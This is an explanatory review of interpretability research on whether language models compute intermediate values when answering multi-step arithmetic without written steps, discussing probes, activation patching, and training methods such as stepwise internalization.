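# Do Language Models Compute Intermediate Results When They Answer Multi-Step Arithmetic Directly?

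## How a model can answer a multi-step sum at once, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Given a problem with several steps, such as a chain of additions and subtractions, current models usually write out their working before they state an answer. When a user tells them to skip the working, they still often get short problems right, but it is hard to know how. The model may have computed the same intermediate values that a person would write down, or it may have reached the answer without them. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for those values inside two models, one only told to answer directly and one trained to do so. Other researchers have done related studies on arithmetic and factual questions.

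### Inside one run of a model

Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. It first splits the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or symbols. For example, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and then revises these vectors in a series of layers. The vector at one token position (a token's place in the text) after one layer is called a hidden state. A model with 32 layers reading 40 tokens therefore produces 32 × 40 hidden states, any of which might hold a value of interest.

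A layer does two things. Its attention part brings in information from other token positions, and its second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the hidden state after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

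where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. Because layers add to the vector, something that an early layer wrote can persist until a late layer needs it.

Two restrictions matter for arithmetic. First, a model has a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. Yu's two models have 80 and 32. Second, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states over the first line of a problem don't depend on the second line. Only the last position can attend to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it the natural place for any computation that depends on the whole input.

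After the last layer, an output layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The scores at the last position determine which token comes next. To produce a second token, the model appends the first one to the text and runs again.

### With written steps and without

Yu's example of a problem looks like this:

```
E=8;
D=E-5;
C=D+2;
B=C+5;
A=B-1;
```

The prompt then asks for the value of A, adds the instruction "You must answer directly with A=xxx", and ends with "A=", so the next token has to be the answer, 9. Yu calls this a five-step problem and counts E=8 as the first step. That step only states a number, so a five-step problem has four operations.

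Without such an instruction, a model would typically write D=3, then C=5, then B=10, and finally A=9. These written steps are a chain of thought. The values 3, 5 and 10 are intermediate results, which come between the given numbers and the final answer when one solves the problem step by step. In implicit reasoning, the model gives its answer without writing any steps.

The surveys define implicit reasoning a little more strongly. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) says that the model first generates a hidden trace, a series of internal states $h_{1:L}$, and then draws its answer from the input and the trace. In explicit reasoning, a series of written steps $y_{1:T}$ replaces the trace. This definition assumes that the hidden states carry out several steps of inference, which is in dispute for a sum like this one. It is safer to use the term only to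 describe the direct answer, and to rely on experiments to find out what happens inside the model.

Writing the steps down lets a model do more computation than a single pass allows. Once the model has written "3" after "D=", that 3 becomes part of the input to the next run and can be processed by every layer. A model that answers directly must do all its work in one pass. For this reason, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe implicit reasoning as bounded by the model's depth, and chain of thought as a way to extend computation beyond the layers. However, every written token requires another run, and Yu names slow and costly output as the motive for trying to do without written steps.

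### Two routes to 9

The stepwise route computes each variable in turn: 8−5=3, then 3+2=5, then 5+5=10, then 10−1=9. Each operation has to wait for the one before.

The other route starts from the observation that A is just a sum of the given numbers with their signs:

$$A = 8 - 5 + 2 + 5 - 1 = 9.$$

Signed numbers can be added in any order and any grouping. One can total the numbers with a plus sign (15) and those with a minus sign (6) and take the difference. One can also cancel the −5 against the +5, take 1 from 8, and add 2, which gives 0 and 7 along the way but never 3, 5 or 10. Adding the signed numbers directly, in whatever order, is the signed-sum shortcut. Adding them strictly from left to right does give 3, 5 and 10 as running totals, because each variable in this problem equals the total so far. The shortcut can therefore form the intermediate results, but it does not have to.

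A transformer is well suited to the regrouped version. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied machines that move from state to state as they read a sequence, the simplest being a counter. They proved that a transformer can reproduce any such machine with a finite number of states using far fewer layers than there are steps. Their general construction combines the *operations* before applying them to a starting state. In Yu's example, "subtract 5" followed by "add 2" amounts to "subtract 3", and "add 5" followed by "subtract 1" amounts to "add 4". Those two combine into "add 1", and 8 plus 1 is 9. Two rounds of pairing cover four operations and three would cover eight, so the depth grows as the logarithm of the length. Simple counting needs even fewer layers, since attention can gather from many positions at once. Liu and colleagues show that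 a single layer can decide whether a sequence holds an odd or even number of ones, because attention adds them up in parallel and the MLP checks the total.

They also trained small transformers on a range of such tasks and found that ordinary training produces shallow solutions, which tended to fail on sequences unlike those in training. Transformers can therefore learn the shortcut, but this does not show that any particular large model uses it on Yu's problems.

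The shortcut depends on a detail of the layout. In every equation of the example the variable comes first and a number is added to it or taken from it. Yu's recipe for generating problems guarantees this: it picks the successive results at random and sets each added number, positive or negative, to the difference between one result and the next. Suppose the fourth line read B=3−C instead. Then C is still 5, but B is −2 and A is −3. Written out,

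$$A = 3 - (8 - 5 + 2) - 1 = 3 - 8 + 5 - 2 - 1 = -3.$$

Every number that went into C has changed sign. Someone who added the numbers with their printed signs would compute 8−5+2+3−1 and get 7.

The rule can be stated generally. Let each equation have the form $v_i = a_i + s_i v_{i-1}$, where $a_i$ is the given number with its printed sign and $s_i$ is −1 if the equation subtracts the variable and +1 if not. Starting from $v_1 = a_1$, the last value is

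$$v_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \,(s_{i+1} s_{i+2} \cdots s_n).$$

In Yu's problems every $s$ is +1, so the bracket drops out. Otherwise the sign of a number depends on how many *later* equations subtract the variable, since each subtraction flips the sign. No position has access to the ones after it, so the hidden states over "E=8" cannot encode whether the 8 will end up positive or negative, and the sign must be determined at later positions.

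A parallel solution still exists. The problem, read from the last equation to the first, resembles a machine that Liu and colleagues describe. It has two commands, "advance" and "reverse", and "reverse" flips the direction of later advances. They prove that a transformer can simulate machines of this class with a depth that does not grow with the length of the sequence. But the model can no longer get the answer by just adding the printed numbers, because it first has to work out the direction in which each one counts.

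Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small GPT-2-type model from scratch on chains of additions and subtractions whose equations came in varying order. On five-operation problems presented in their natural order, it scored 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. A model that worked out each variable in turn should score about the same in all three cases, since 3−C is no harder than C−3 once C is known. Lin and colleagues conclude that their model was chaining the numbers directly.

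### Where an intermediate result could appear

The model could take the stepwise route while reading the prompt, rather than at the end. Once it has read "D=E-5;" it has everything it needs to compute D, so a hidden state at the semicolon could already hold 3. Hidden states at the ends of the next two lines could hold 5 and 10. The final position would then only have to retrieve B and subtract 1. The model can't compute each value on its own line if an equation uses a variable that is defined later. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, note the earliest equation at which each variable's value can be known. In a problem such as A=1+B, B=2+3, the value of A can't be known until the second equation.

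When Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of small model on equations in a fixed, natural order, it appeared to compute each result at the end of its equation and use it in deeper layers for the next one. The later step needs deeper layers because a layer reads only what the layer below it has produced, at its own position or an earlier one. If D is ready after layer 10, the positions over C's equation can use it from layer 11 on. Starting early therefore spreads the work over more token positions but doesn't reduce the number of layers the model needs. A search confined to the final token could also miss values that the model computed earlier in the text.

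### Reading and altering hidden states

The oldest of the tools that the later experiments use is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). It is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that a researcher trains to read a chosen value from a hidden state. To look for D, the researcher runs the model on thousands of problems with the same layout and different numbers, saves the hidden state at one layer and one token position each time, and labels it with the true value of D. The probe then learns a table of weights *W* and a list of offsets *b* such that

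$$\text{predicted value} = \arg\max\,(W h + b).$$

If D can be anything from 0 to 19, *W* has twenty rows, one for each candidate value. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, with the weights taken from its row, and "argmax" picks the candidate with the highest score. Researchers measure the probe's accuracy on problems it has not seen, where guessing at random among twenty equally common values would be right 5% of the time. Kudo and colleagues train a separate probe for every combination of variable, layer and token position, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They keep any sum that occurs in the training problems, such as 1+2, out of the test problems so that the probe cannot rely on memorized results.

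A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state can recover the value. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present in a form that no weighted sum will extract.

The logit lens needs no training. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits it to nostalgebraist, who described it in 2020. One takes a hidden state from the middle of the stack and passes it straight to the model's own output layer, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

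$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U h_\ell,$$

where $W_U$ is the table of weights that normally turns the last hidden state into scores for tokens. Applied at the final "=" of the example, it would show whether "3" or "10" ranks high in some middle layer before "9" takes over. The logit lens tests whether the model's own output layer favours the value at that point. This is a different test from the probe's, because a middle layer may store a number in a format that a trained probe can pick up and the output layer cannot. Barez and colleagues count this mismatch as the method's main limitation.

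Both methods only observe hidden states, while activation patching replaces one to test whether the answer depends on it. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves a hidden state, and inserts it at the matching place while the model processes another input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a model completes with "Rome". They took the hidden state after layer 20 at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, and inserted it at the same layer in the Colosseum run. The model then answered "Paris".

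For the sum, a researcher could run the model on a second problem that differs only in its first line, E=6, so that D is 1 and A is 7. The researcher then copies the hidden state at the end of D's equation from this run into the original run. If the answer moves from 9 toward 7, the later computation was using something stored in that state. If it stays at 9, the model may be getting 8 and −5 directly from their own positions, as the signed-sum shortcut would allow.

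A shift toward 7 does not establish what the hidden state held, since it might have held a copy of E as well as the value of D. Lin and colleagues therefore change the given numbers while holding the intermediate result fixed. In the example, E=6 and D=E−3 would again make D equal to 3. If swapping in the hidden state from that version doesn't change the answer, but swapping in one with D=1 does, then the later steps depend on the value of D and not on the numbers that produced it.

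## Yu's experiment: prompted and trained models compared

Yu (2024) first reported the experiment in *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning*, using a single model that was only prompted to answer directly. By the fourth and final version, in January 2025, Yu had added a model trained to answer directly and changed the title to a question, *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* The probes recovered the intermediate results from the trained model but hardly at all from the prompted one.

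### The problems and the probes

Yu generated 2,000 problems of three to five steps in the format shown earlier. The generator draws every value in a problem, from the given number to the answer, uniformly between 0 and 19, so knowing one value doesn't help in guessing the next.

Yu saved hidden states only at the last token of the prompt, then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each step to predict that step's value. Yu used 1,600 problems for training and 400 for testing. With a test set of this size, chance can shift a score near 50% by about five points either way, so small differences between layers mean little.

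The prompted model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters and 80 layers. Yu chose a large model because models of around 7 billion parameters could hardly solve these problems without written steps. To save computation, Yu ran Qwen with its weights compressed to four bits each and averaged the hidden states of each pair of neighbouring layers. This left 40 vectors per problem, which meant 200 probes for a five-step problem.

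### Training a model to drop its written steps

The other model, Mistral 7B, is about a tenth of Qwen's size and has 32 layers. It had been trained with Stepwise Internalization. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this method, which starts with a model that has learned to write out its steps and deletes those steps a few tokens at a time as training continues.

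Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with 12 × 34, writing every number with its last digit first. The model first learns to continue "2 1 × 4 3 =" with the two partial products, "8 4 + 0 6 3" (48 + 360), and then the answer, "8 0 4" (408). The next stage removes the first "8" from the training text, so the model has to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3". Later stages remove the "4", then the plus sign, and so on until the answer directly follows the question. Each stage removes only a small part of the working, and the model only has to make up for that part.

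If *x* is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the tokens of the working and *y* is the answer, then training step *t* minimizes

$$-\log P_\theta\big(y,\; z_{1+\min(s(t),\,m)\,:\,m} \mid x\big), \qquad s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\, \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor,$$

where *T* is the number of training steps in one pass through the data and Δ is the number of tokens to delete per pass. Deng and colleagues used Δ = 8. With Δ = 16, training on the multiplication of seven-digit numbers did not converge.

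Each deletion changes the training objective abruptly, which can undo what the model has learned. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways. They reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, whenever they deleted another token. They also deleted more tokens than scheduled about 2% of the time, to give the model some practice at the next stage. When they left out either method, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication fell to zero and did not recover.

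Deleting the working from its end also gave much worse results than deleting it from its beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can spread early steps across all the input positions, while late steps have to fit into the few positions just before the answer. If so, some of the internalized work may happen at earlier positions, which Yu's probes did not cover because they were applied only to the last one.

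The method made a large difference on multiplication. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached 99% on products of two nine-digit numbers, while the same model trained without written steps got only 29% on four-digit numbers. Mistral 7B gained less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, scoring 51% compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Deng and colleagues noted that their models lose the readable steps and suggested that probes might recover them from the hidden states.

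### What the probes found

In Qwen's late layers, the probes could recover the first value and the final answer, but hardly any of the values between them. In the example from the previous section, they would find 8 and 9 but not 3, 5 or 10. Yu had already observed in the earlier version that the curve for the answer rose sharply in the last layers, even though the third and fourth values had not yet appeared.

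In Mistral, each value became readable in later layers than the one before, as the stepwise route predicts. On five-step problems, however, the model reached its last layer before the sequence was complete. Its 32 layers allowed an average of eight for each of the four operations, and Mistral apparently needed more. The fixed depth of a transformer thus seems to have set a practical limit at about the length of Yu's longest problems.

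The sequence in Mistral is good evidence that the model computes the intermediate results, but weaker evidence of how or where it does so. The model could have computed the values while reading the problem and copied them to the last position later. The signed-sum shortcut, applied from left to right, would also produce the same sequence.

A closer study of another model trained by step removal supports the idea that this training creates internal steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used step removal to train a two-layer model to multiply four-digit numbers. The model got every test problem right, while one with the same design and ordinary training got less than 1% right. For each digit of the answer, they trained a probe to read the sum that determines it, which is the relevant digit products plus the carry. The probes had much smaller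 errors in the successful model.

That model also stored its results at earlier positions. In its first layer, each attention head picked out a pair of digits, one from each number, and the model kept their product at that position. The second layer then collected the products needed for the next digit of the answer. The written working in the training data instead multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and added up the results. So the model had learned to use intermediate values, but it did not simply carry out the written steps internally. Searching only for the written values could therefore underestimate how much such a model computes.

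Bai and colleagues also trained a model without written steps, rewarding it instead for making those sums readable in its second layer. This model reached 99% accuracy.

### The same problems in another layout

Yu next changed how the problems were presented without changing the arithmetic. One variant reverses the order of the equations, so the text begins with A=B-1 and ends with E=8. Another divides every number by 10, so E=8 becomes E=0.8 and the answer becomes 0.9. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were correct.

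| Model and problem length | Original | Reversed | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 steps (earlier version) | 85.0 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen, 5 steps (earlier version) | 54.0 | 13.7 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, 5 steps (final version) | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |
| Mistral, 3 steps (final version) | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With written steps, accuracy was at or near 100% in every layout. Lin and colleagues cite Yu's work as evidence that even the best large models of the time struggled with implicit reasoning.

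Reversal has a large effect on Qwen in both versions, 40 points in one and 50 in the other. Dividing by 10 has a less certain effect. It lowered Qwen's score on five-step problems by 17 points in the earlier version but only 6 in the final one.

Yu remarks that such changes would hardly make the problems harder for a human. But a person can start from the bottom line and work upwards, while a transformer can't use a line before it has read it. In the reversed layout, no variable has a known value until the last equation, so the model can't do any of the four operations before then. This makes the reversed problem harder even for a model that works step by step. The drop would be surprising in a model that just adds the signed numbers, since their sum is the same in any order.

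When the problems were reversed, Mistral no longer answered correctly, and Yu's probe could read only the first value, not the intermediate results. This suggests that the sequence of values in the original layout was connected to Mistral's success there. It's only a correlation, though, because Yu did not alter any hidden states to see whether the answers changed.

### From missing values to "experience"

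The earlier version made a broader claim on less evidence. Yu tested only Qwen, with values from −10 to 10, and averaged its hidden states over blocks of four layers. Yu could partly read the second value from these averages in both three-step and five-step problems, and took this to mean that Qwen might be able to do two operations in a row but no more. The final version reports hardly any trace of the middle values. The reason for the difference is unclear because Yu also changed the range of values and the averaging between versions.

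Yu concluded at that stage that language models do not reason step by step in arithmetic unless they write the steps down. Mistral is a counterexample, so the final version limits the claim to prompted models. In the second version, Yu also acknowledged that a failed linear probe cannot prove a value is absent. The final version omits this caveat, although it still applies to the Qwen result.

What remains is Yu's inference that Qwen answers from "experience", by which Yu means its memory of the many problems and answers it saw in training. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

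1. Qwen often gets the answer right without writing any steps. The data support this: it solved 65% of five-step problems, where random guessing would get about 5%.
2. The middle values are hardly readable at the last token of the prompt. The data support this as well, for linear probes.
3. If Qwen worked step by step, those values would be readable there. Yu didn't test this. Mistral shows that the probes can find such values in some models, but its training may be the reason they were so easy to find.
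4. A model that works step by step would cope with a change of layout. The data count against this. Mistral has the readable steps, and reversal hurt it at least as badly as it hurt Qwen.
5. A model that doesn't work step by step must be relying on remembered answers. Yu offers no data for this, and did not compare problems that Qwen was likely to have seen with ones it was not.

The last premise is the weakest. Five values between 0 and 19 can form 3.2 million different sequences, so Qwen can hardly have memorized most of these problems whole. It might have memorized fragments, or it might compute the answer without the middle values, as the signed-sum shortcut can. The experiment shows that the two models differ in what a linear probe can read at the last position, but explaining that difference by "experience" is a guess.

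### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

If Mistral ran out of layers, one remedy is to run a model several times before it answers, without making it write anything. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with "continuous thoughts". After reading the question, the model passes its last hidden state through a small network and feeds the result back in as the next input, as though it were a token. It does this six times and then answers.

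The same model learns two tasks at once. As the "teacher" it writes out the steps and the answer, and as the "student" it produces the six vectors and the answer. Training also pushes the student's hidden states in every layer toward the teacher's at the token just before the answer. With GPT-2, Shen and colleagues got 43.7% on GSM8K, compared with 44.1% with written steps and 30.1% with Deng and colleagues' method.

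Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined what the six vectors hold. They trained a three-layer CODI model on chains in which each operation multiplies the current value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For 7, 3 and 20, the intermediate result is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the correct answer is 41, the remainder from 22 × 20 + 1 = 441.

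On problems with two operations, CODI did work step by step. Linear probes read the intermediate result in all six vectors with nearly 100% accuracy. Liang and Pan also copied hidden states between pairs of problems that shared the last number but had different intermediate results. Copying them just before the first vector changed the answer to that of the other problem in 90% of cases, and copying them at the second vector did so in 72%. Copying them at the sixth vector had no effect even though the value was still readable there, so a probe can find a value at a place where the model no longer depends on it.

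With three operations, both intermediate results usually appeared, one after the other. With four or more operations (four is a five-step problem in Yu's count), only the last one or two appeared. A shortage of vectors was not the obstacle, because when Liang and Pan tried between one and 20 vectors on chains of 31 operations, more vectors did not reliably produce a longer sequence.

They argue that the model did not need to remember the early values. Multiplying by 20 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so in the example 27 or 32 would have led to the same answer as 22. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 give different values the same remainder. A long chain usually has one of these multipliers very near the end, so most of what came before it hardly affects the answer. When Liang and Pan divided by 41, a prime number, no multiplier did this. The last intermediate result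 could no longer be read from the vectors, and accuracy over chains of all lengths fell from 44% to 9%. A model that wrote its steps scored 100% with both divisors.

Adding or subtracting the same number never makes two different values equal either, so a model can't save work on Yu's problems by forgetting the early values. It may be able to combine the operations instead.

Liang and Pan also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer on the same kind of task, with only final answers to learn from and no extra vectors. On chains of five operations, it computed every intermediate result, each readable at the position of the next given number. A five-layer model showed almost no trace of these results. The three-layer model learned to work step by step without being trained on written steps, and it did this work as it processed the problem, at positions Yu did not probe.

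## What the probe could miss, and whether addition needs steps

Yu's probes barely detected the intermediate results in the prompted Qwen model, but they covered only one token position and, being linear, could only read values that a weighted sum recovers. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, searched more widely in Qwen-72B, an older model of the same family and size. They found partial sums at positions that Yu did not examine. In some layers, these sums were in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

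### Other positions and other formats

Chen and colleagues had the model answer plain sums such as 13+24+41= directly, and probed its hidden states at the plus signs and the equals sign. By the second plus sign, the model has read 13 and 24, so a hidden state there could hold 37. Each probe chose among ten possible sums, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, for two ranges of layers.

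| Position | First ten layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 92 | 100 |
| Third plus sign | 92 | 99 |
| Fourth plus sign | 92 | 74 |
| Fifth plus sign | 87 | 62 |
| Equals sign | 75 | 37 |

The probes behind these figures had an extra layer, so they could detect patterns that no weighted sum can. On three-digit sums, Chen and colleagues compared them with single-layer probes, which are linear like Yu's. The linear probes worked up to about layer 50, but their accuracy fell to almost zero between layers 50 and 65, where the larger probes could still recover the sums. If the newer Qwen model changes how it represents numbers in the same way, linear probes would miss the intermediate results in those layers. That would not explain why Yu's probes also hardly found them before layer 50.

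To test whether the model uses what it stores at the plus signs, Chen and colleagues stopped every position after the first plus sign from attending to the first number. The number's value could then reach later positions only through that plus sign. The model still got some sums of one-digit numbers right, though far fewer than before, which shows that a plus sign can relay a number. But the model has read only one number by the first plus sign, so there is no partial sum to store there, and the test doesn't show whether the model uses the partial sums at later plus signs.

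Yu may also have searched for the wrong values. Chen and colleagues tracked the layers at which different totals became readable in sums of four numbers, a+b+c+d. Accuracy peaked first for c+d, then for b+c+d, and then for the whole sum. They take this as evidence that the model adds one number at a time, but the order runs from the end of the sum to its beginning. In Yu's example, a model that added backwards would form the totals −1, 4, 6, 1 and 9, but the probes targeted 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9.

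Kudo and colleagues probed every position and layer, including in a test that required Qwen2.5-7B to answer directly. The problems had the form A=1+B, B=2+3, where B is the only intermediate result, and the model got 77.8% of them right. At the best position and layer, a probe recovered B in 69% of problems before the model began its answer and in 79% after. Kudo and colleagues required 90% before they counted a value as computed, so by their standard the model never computed B. That standard is strict here, because if the model computed B only when it answered correctly, even a perfect probe would score about 78%. They suggest that B is missing when the model fails, but confirming this would require comparing the probe's result with the model's answer on each problem.

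### When the probe does the adding

A probe can also recover a value that the model never computed, if the hidden state holds the numbers that make it up. Suppose a hidden state *h* encodes two signed numbers linearly, so that there are lists of weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ with $u_1 \cdot h = a_1$ and $u_2 \cdot h = a_2$. Their sum is then

$$s = a_1 + a_2 = (u_1 + u_2) \cdot h,$$

which is also a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*. Yu's probe gives each candidate value *k* a score. If its row of weights for *k* is $2k(u_1 + u_2)$ and its offset is $-k^2$, the score is

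$$2ks - k^2 = s^2 - (s-k)^2.$$

The term $s^2$ is the same for every candidate, so the highest score goes to the *k* nearest to *s*. For 8 and −5, where *s* is 3, the candidates 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The same construction works for any number of terms. A linear probe can therefore do the addition itself, and it will get it right even for numbers it has never seen together. Kudo and colleagues kept sums from the training problems out of the test problems, which prevents the probe from memorizing answers but not from doing the addition.

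It is uncertain how far real models meet the condition. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) asked several models, including Mistral-7B, for the sum of two numbers of two to ten digits. In LLaMA-2-7B, linear probes could read each number at every later position, though less precisely at the last one. However, Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict the logarithm of each number, and a weighted sum of logarithms does not give the logarithm of a sum. Even when errors of up to 1% counted as correct, the probes were right less than half the time. A model may encode Yu's smaller numbers more exactly, but it would also have to encode each one together with its sign.

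Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether their probes were doing the arithmetic themselves. They gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions and trained probes to read the first digit of the correct sum at the equals sign. By layer 5, probes could read the digits of the two given numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add should therefore have found the sum's first digit at layer 5 too, but accuracy on that digit passed 90% only in much deeper layers. This is evidence that the probes weren't doing the addition, but it isn't conclusive, because the probes that read the given numbers were nonlinear, and the early layers may not hold those numbers in a form that a probe could use to add them.

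The high scores in the first ten layers of Qwen-72B are more suspect. When Chen and colleagues told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple", the probes read the partial sums just as well in those layers, but less accurately in later ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the early layers add numbers regardless of the task. The early layers may instead only hold the numbers, and the probe may add them.

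The same doubt applies to the sequence of values that Yu found in Mistral. If the given numbers all reached the last position in the same layer, a probe that does the addition itself would find all the intermediate results there at once, which Yu did not see. But if the numbers arrived one after another, in the order of the equations, such a probe would produce the same sequence that Yu took as evidence of calculation.

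If Qwen's last position had held all the signed numbers in a precise linear form, a well-trained probe could have added them itself to get 3, 5 and 10. The probe's failure to find these values suggests that the position held neither the intermediate results nor the complete set of given numbers in that form. But the answer does appear there, so Qwen must do some of the adding elsewhere or in a format the probe can't read.

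This inference assumes that the probe had enough training data. Yu's 1,600 training problems provide about 80 examples of each value. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-72B consists of 8,192 numbers, so a probe with 20 candidate values has 163,840 weights. Very different settings of these weights fit the training problems perfectly, and some of them work badly on new problems. The probe can still detect a strong signal, as it did for the first value and the answer, but it may miss a weak one. Mistral's hidden states are half as wide, so the comparison between the two models is uneven.

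More data would not show whether the model or the probe is doing the adding. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends a comparison with a task that only the probe could have learned. For arithmetic, *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) recommends comparisons with the raw input and with an untrained network, because probes could read some digit-based quantities even from an untrained language model. A control for Yu's problems could be a total that the solution never needs, such as the 8 from the first line plus the 5 from the fourth. If the probes read that 13 as easily as 3, 5 and 10, they would probably be doing the adding. Some overlap between these numbers is likely in any case. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that related arithmetic quantities often share the same parts of a hidden state because they depend on the same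 digits.

A value can also be readable without influencing the answer, as with CODI's sixth vector. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The formula for the digit at position *D* first divides *N* by $B^D$, and a linear probe at the token for *D* explained 96% of the variation in this quotient. It could explain much of that variation even before the transformers were trained. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that token with its counterpart from another problem. The answer never changed when the other problem differed only in *N* or only in *B*, but when it differed only in *D*, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.8% of the time. So the quotient was readable at that token, but only *D* affected the output from there. The values in Mistral could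 likewise be readable without affecting its answers.

### Adding three numbers at the last position

A model may not need intermediate results at earlier positions. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections inside Llama-3-8B to find out how few it needs for sums such as 42+20−15.

In the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, they kept each position from receiving information about the other numbers. They did this by replacing each hidden state with its average over many problems that had the same token in that place and different numbers elsewhere. The state at "20" could still reflect that 20 was the second number in a sum, but not that the first was 42. For the next two layers, they let the last position attend to all the others. In the remaining 15 layers, the last position had to finish the calculation without attending to the others.

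This reduced model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers on problems of the form A+B+C, 94% on A+B−C, and 99.5% on A−B−C. It kept only 31% on A−B+C, but the full model solved just 30% of those problems. In the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which solves all four types well, the same reduction kept about 97% or more of the correct answers on each type.

Llama therefore does not need to compute 42+20 at the second number and pass 62 along. Mamidanna and colleagues also found three attention heads that each focused on a different one of the three numbers, which suggests that the numbers reach the last position separately, as they would in the signed-sum shortcut. But the last position still has 15 layers in which to combine them, so it could compute 62 before subtracting 15.

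The same reduced model failed when the numbers were assigned to variables. In a line of Python such as `a = 42; b = 20; print(a + b)`, the full model predicted the output correctly 99.9% of the time, and the reduced model still got only 0.1% of those right. This problem has two numbers and no intermediate result, so the reduced model can't have failed because it lacked an extra step of addition. A likely reason is that it couldn't link each name to its number, which the full model may do in the early layers that Mamidanna and colleagues disabled. Yu's problems require such a link on almost every line, so the result for plain sums may not apply to them. The method also requires each number to be a single token, which rules out Qwen models because they split numbers into digits.

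### Equation order and subtracted variables

Training can determine which route a transformer learns. When Lin and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on equations in their natural order, it solved every problem of up to five operations, the longest in its training data. It solved 99% of problems with six operations and nearly 90% with seven. In activation patching, the effect of changing the given numbers faded over later equations if the intermediate result stayed the same, as expected of a model that computes step by step.

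They confirmed this by limiting how many tokens back each position could attend. Each equation was six tokens long. With a six-token window, the model could no longer solve the problems, but its accuracy recovered quickly once the window was long enough to include the previous equation's result.

The model that Lin and colleagues trained on shuffled equations took the shortcut instead, and failed when equations subtracted a variable. Patching in a larger GPT-2 model showed why. Only the hidden states at the given numbers and at the output affected the answer, unless an equation subtracted a variable, in which case the state at the variable also mattered. More training data helped but didn't fix the problem. After training on data that included 500,000 different patterns of five-operation problems, the larger model scored 100% on problems in the natural order with no subtracted variables,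 but 47% on those with four.

Lin and colleagues then gave four large models from 2024 three-operation problems, such as a=4+14, c=a−12, s=6−c, without extra training. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% when no equation subtracted a variable to about 30% when two did. It did better on nine-operation problems with no subtracted variables than on three-operation problems with two, so the length of the chain was not the main obstacle. The other models, including Qwen2.5-72B, which Yu also used, got much worse too.

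This is what one would expect from models that add the printed numbers, but accuracy is only indirect evidence. The wrong answers would be better evidence. In the example, *s* is 0, while adding the numbers with their printed signs gives 4+14−12+6=12, so a model that relies on the shortcut should often answer 12.

None of Yu's problems subtracts a variable, so they cannot test for this weakness, but they do show that the order of the equations matters. Reversing the equations cut Qwen's accuracy on problems with three operations from 83% to 42%, which should not happen if the model adds signed numbers in any order. Lin and colleagues found that order mattered much less than subtracted variables. When they put the problems into words, GPT-4o scored 94% in the natural order and 93% in reverse. Their problems were shorter, since the first equation already adds two given numbers, and this may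 explain part of the disagreement.

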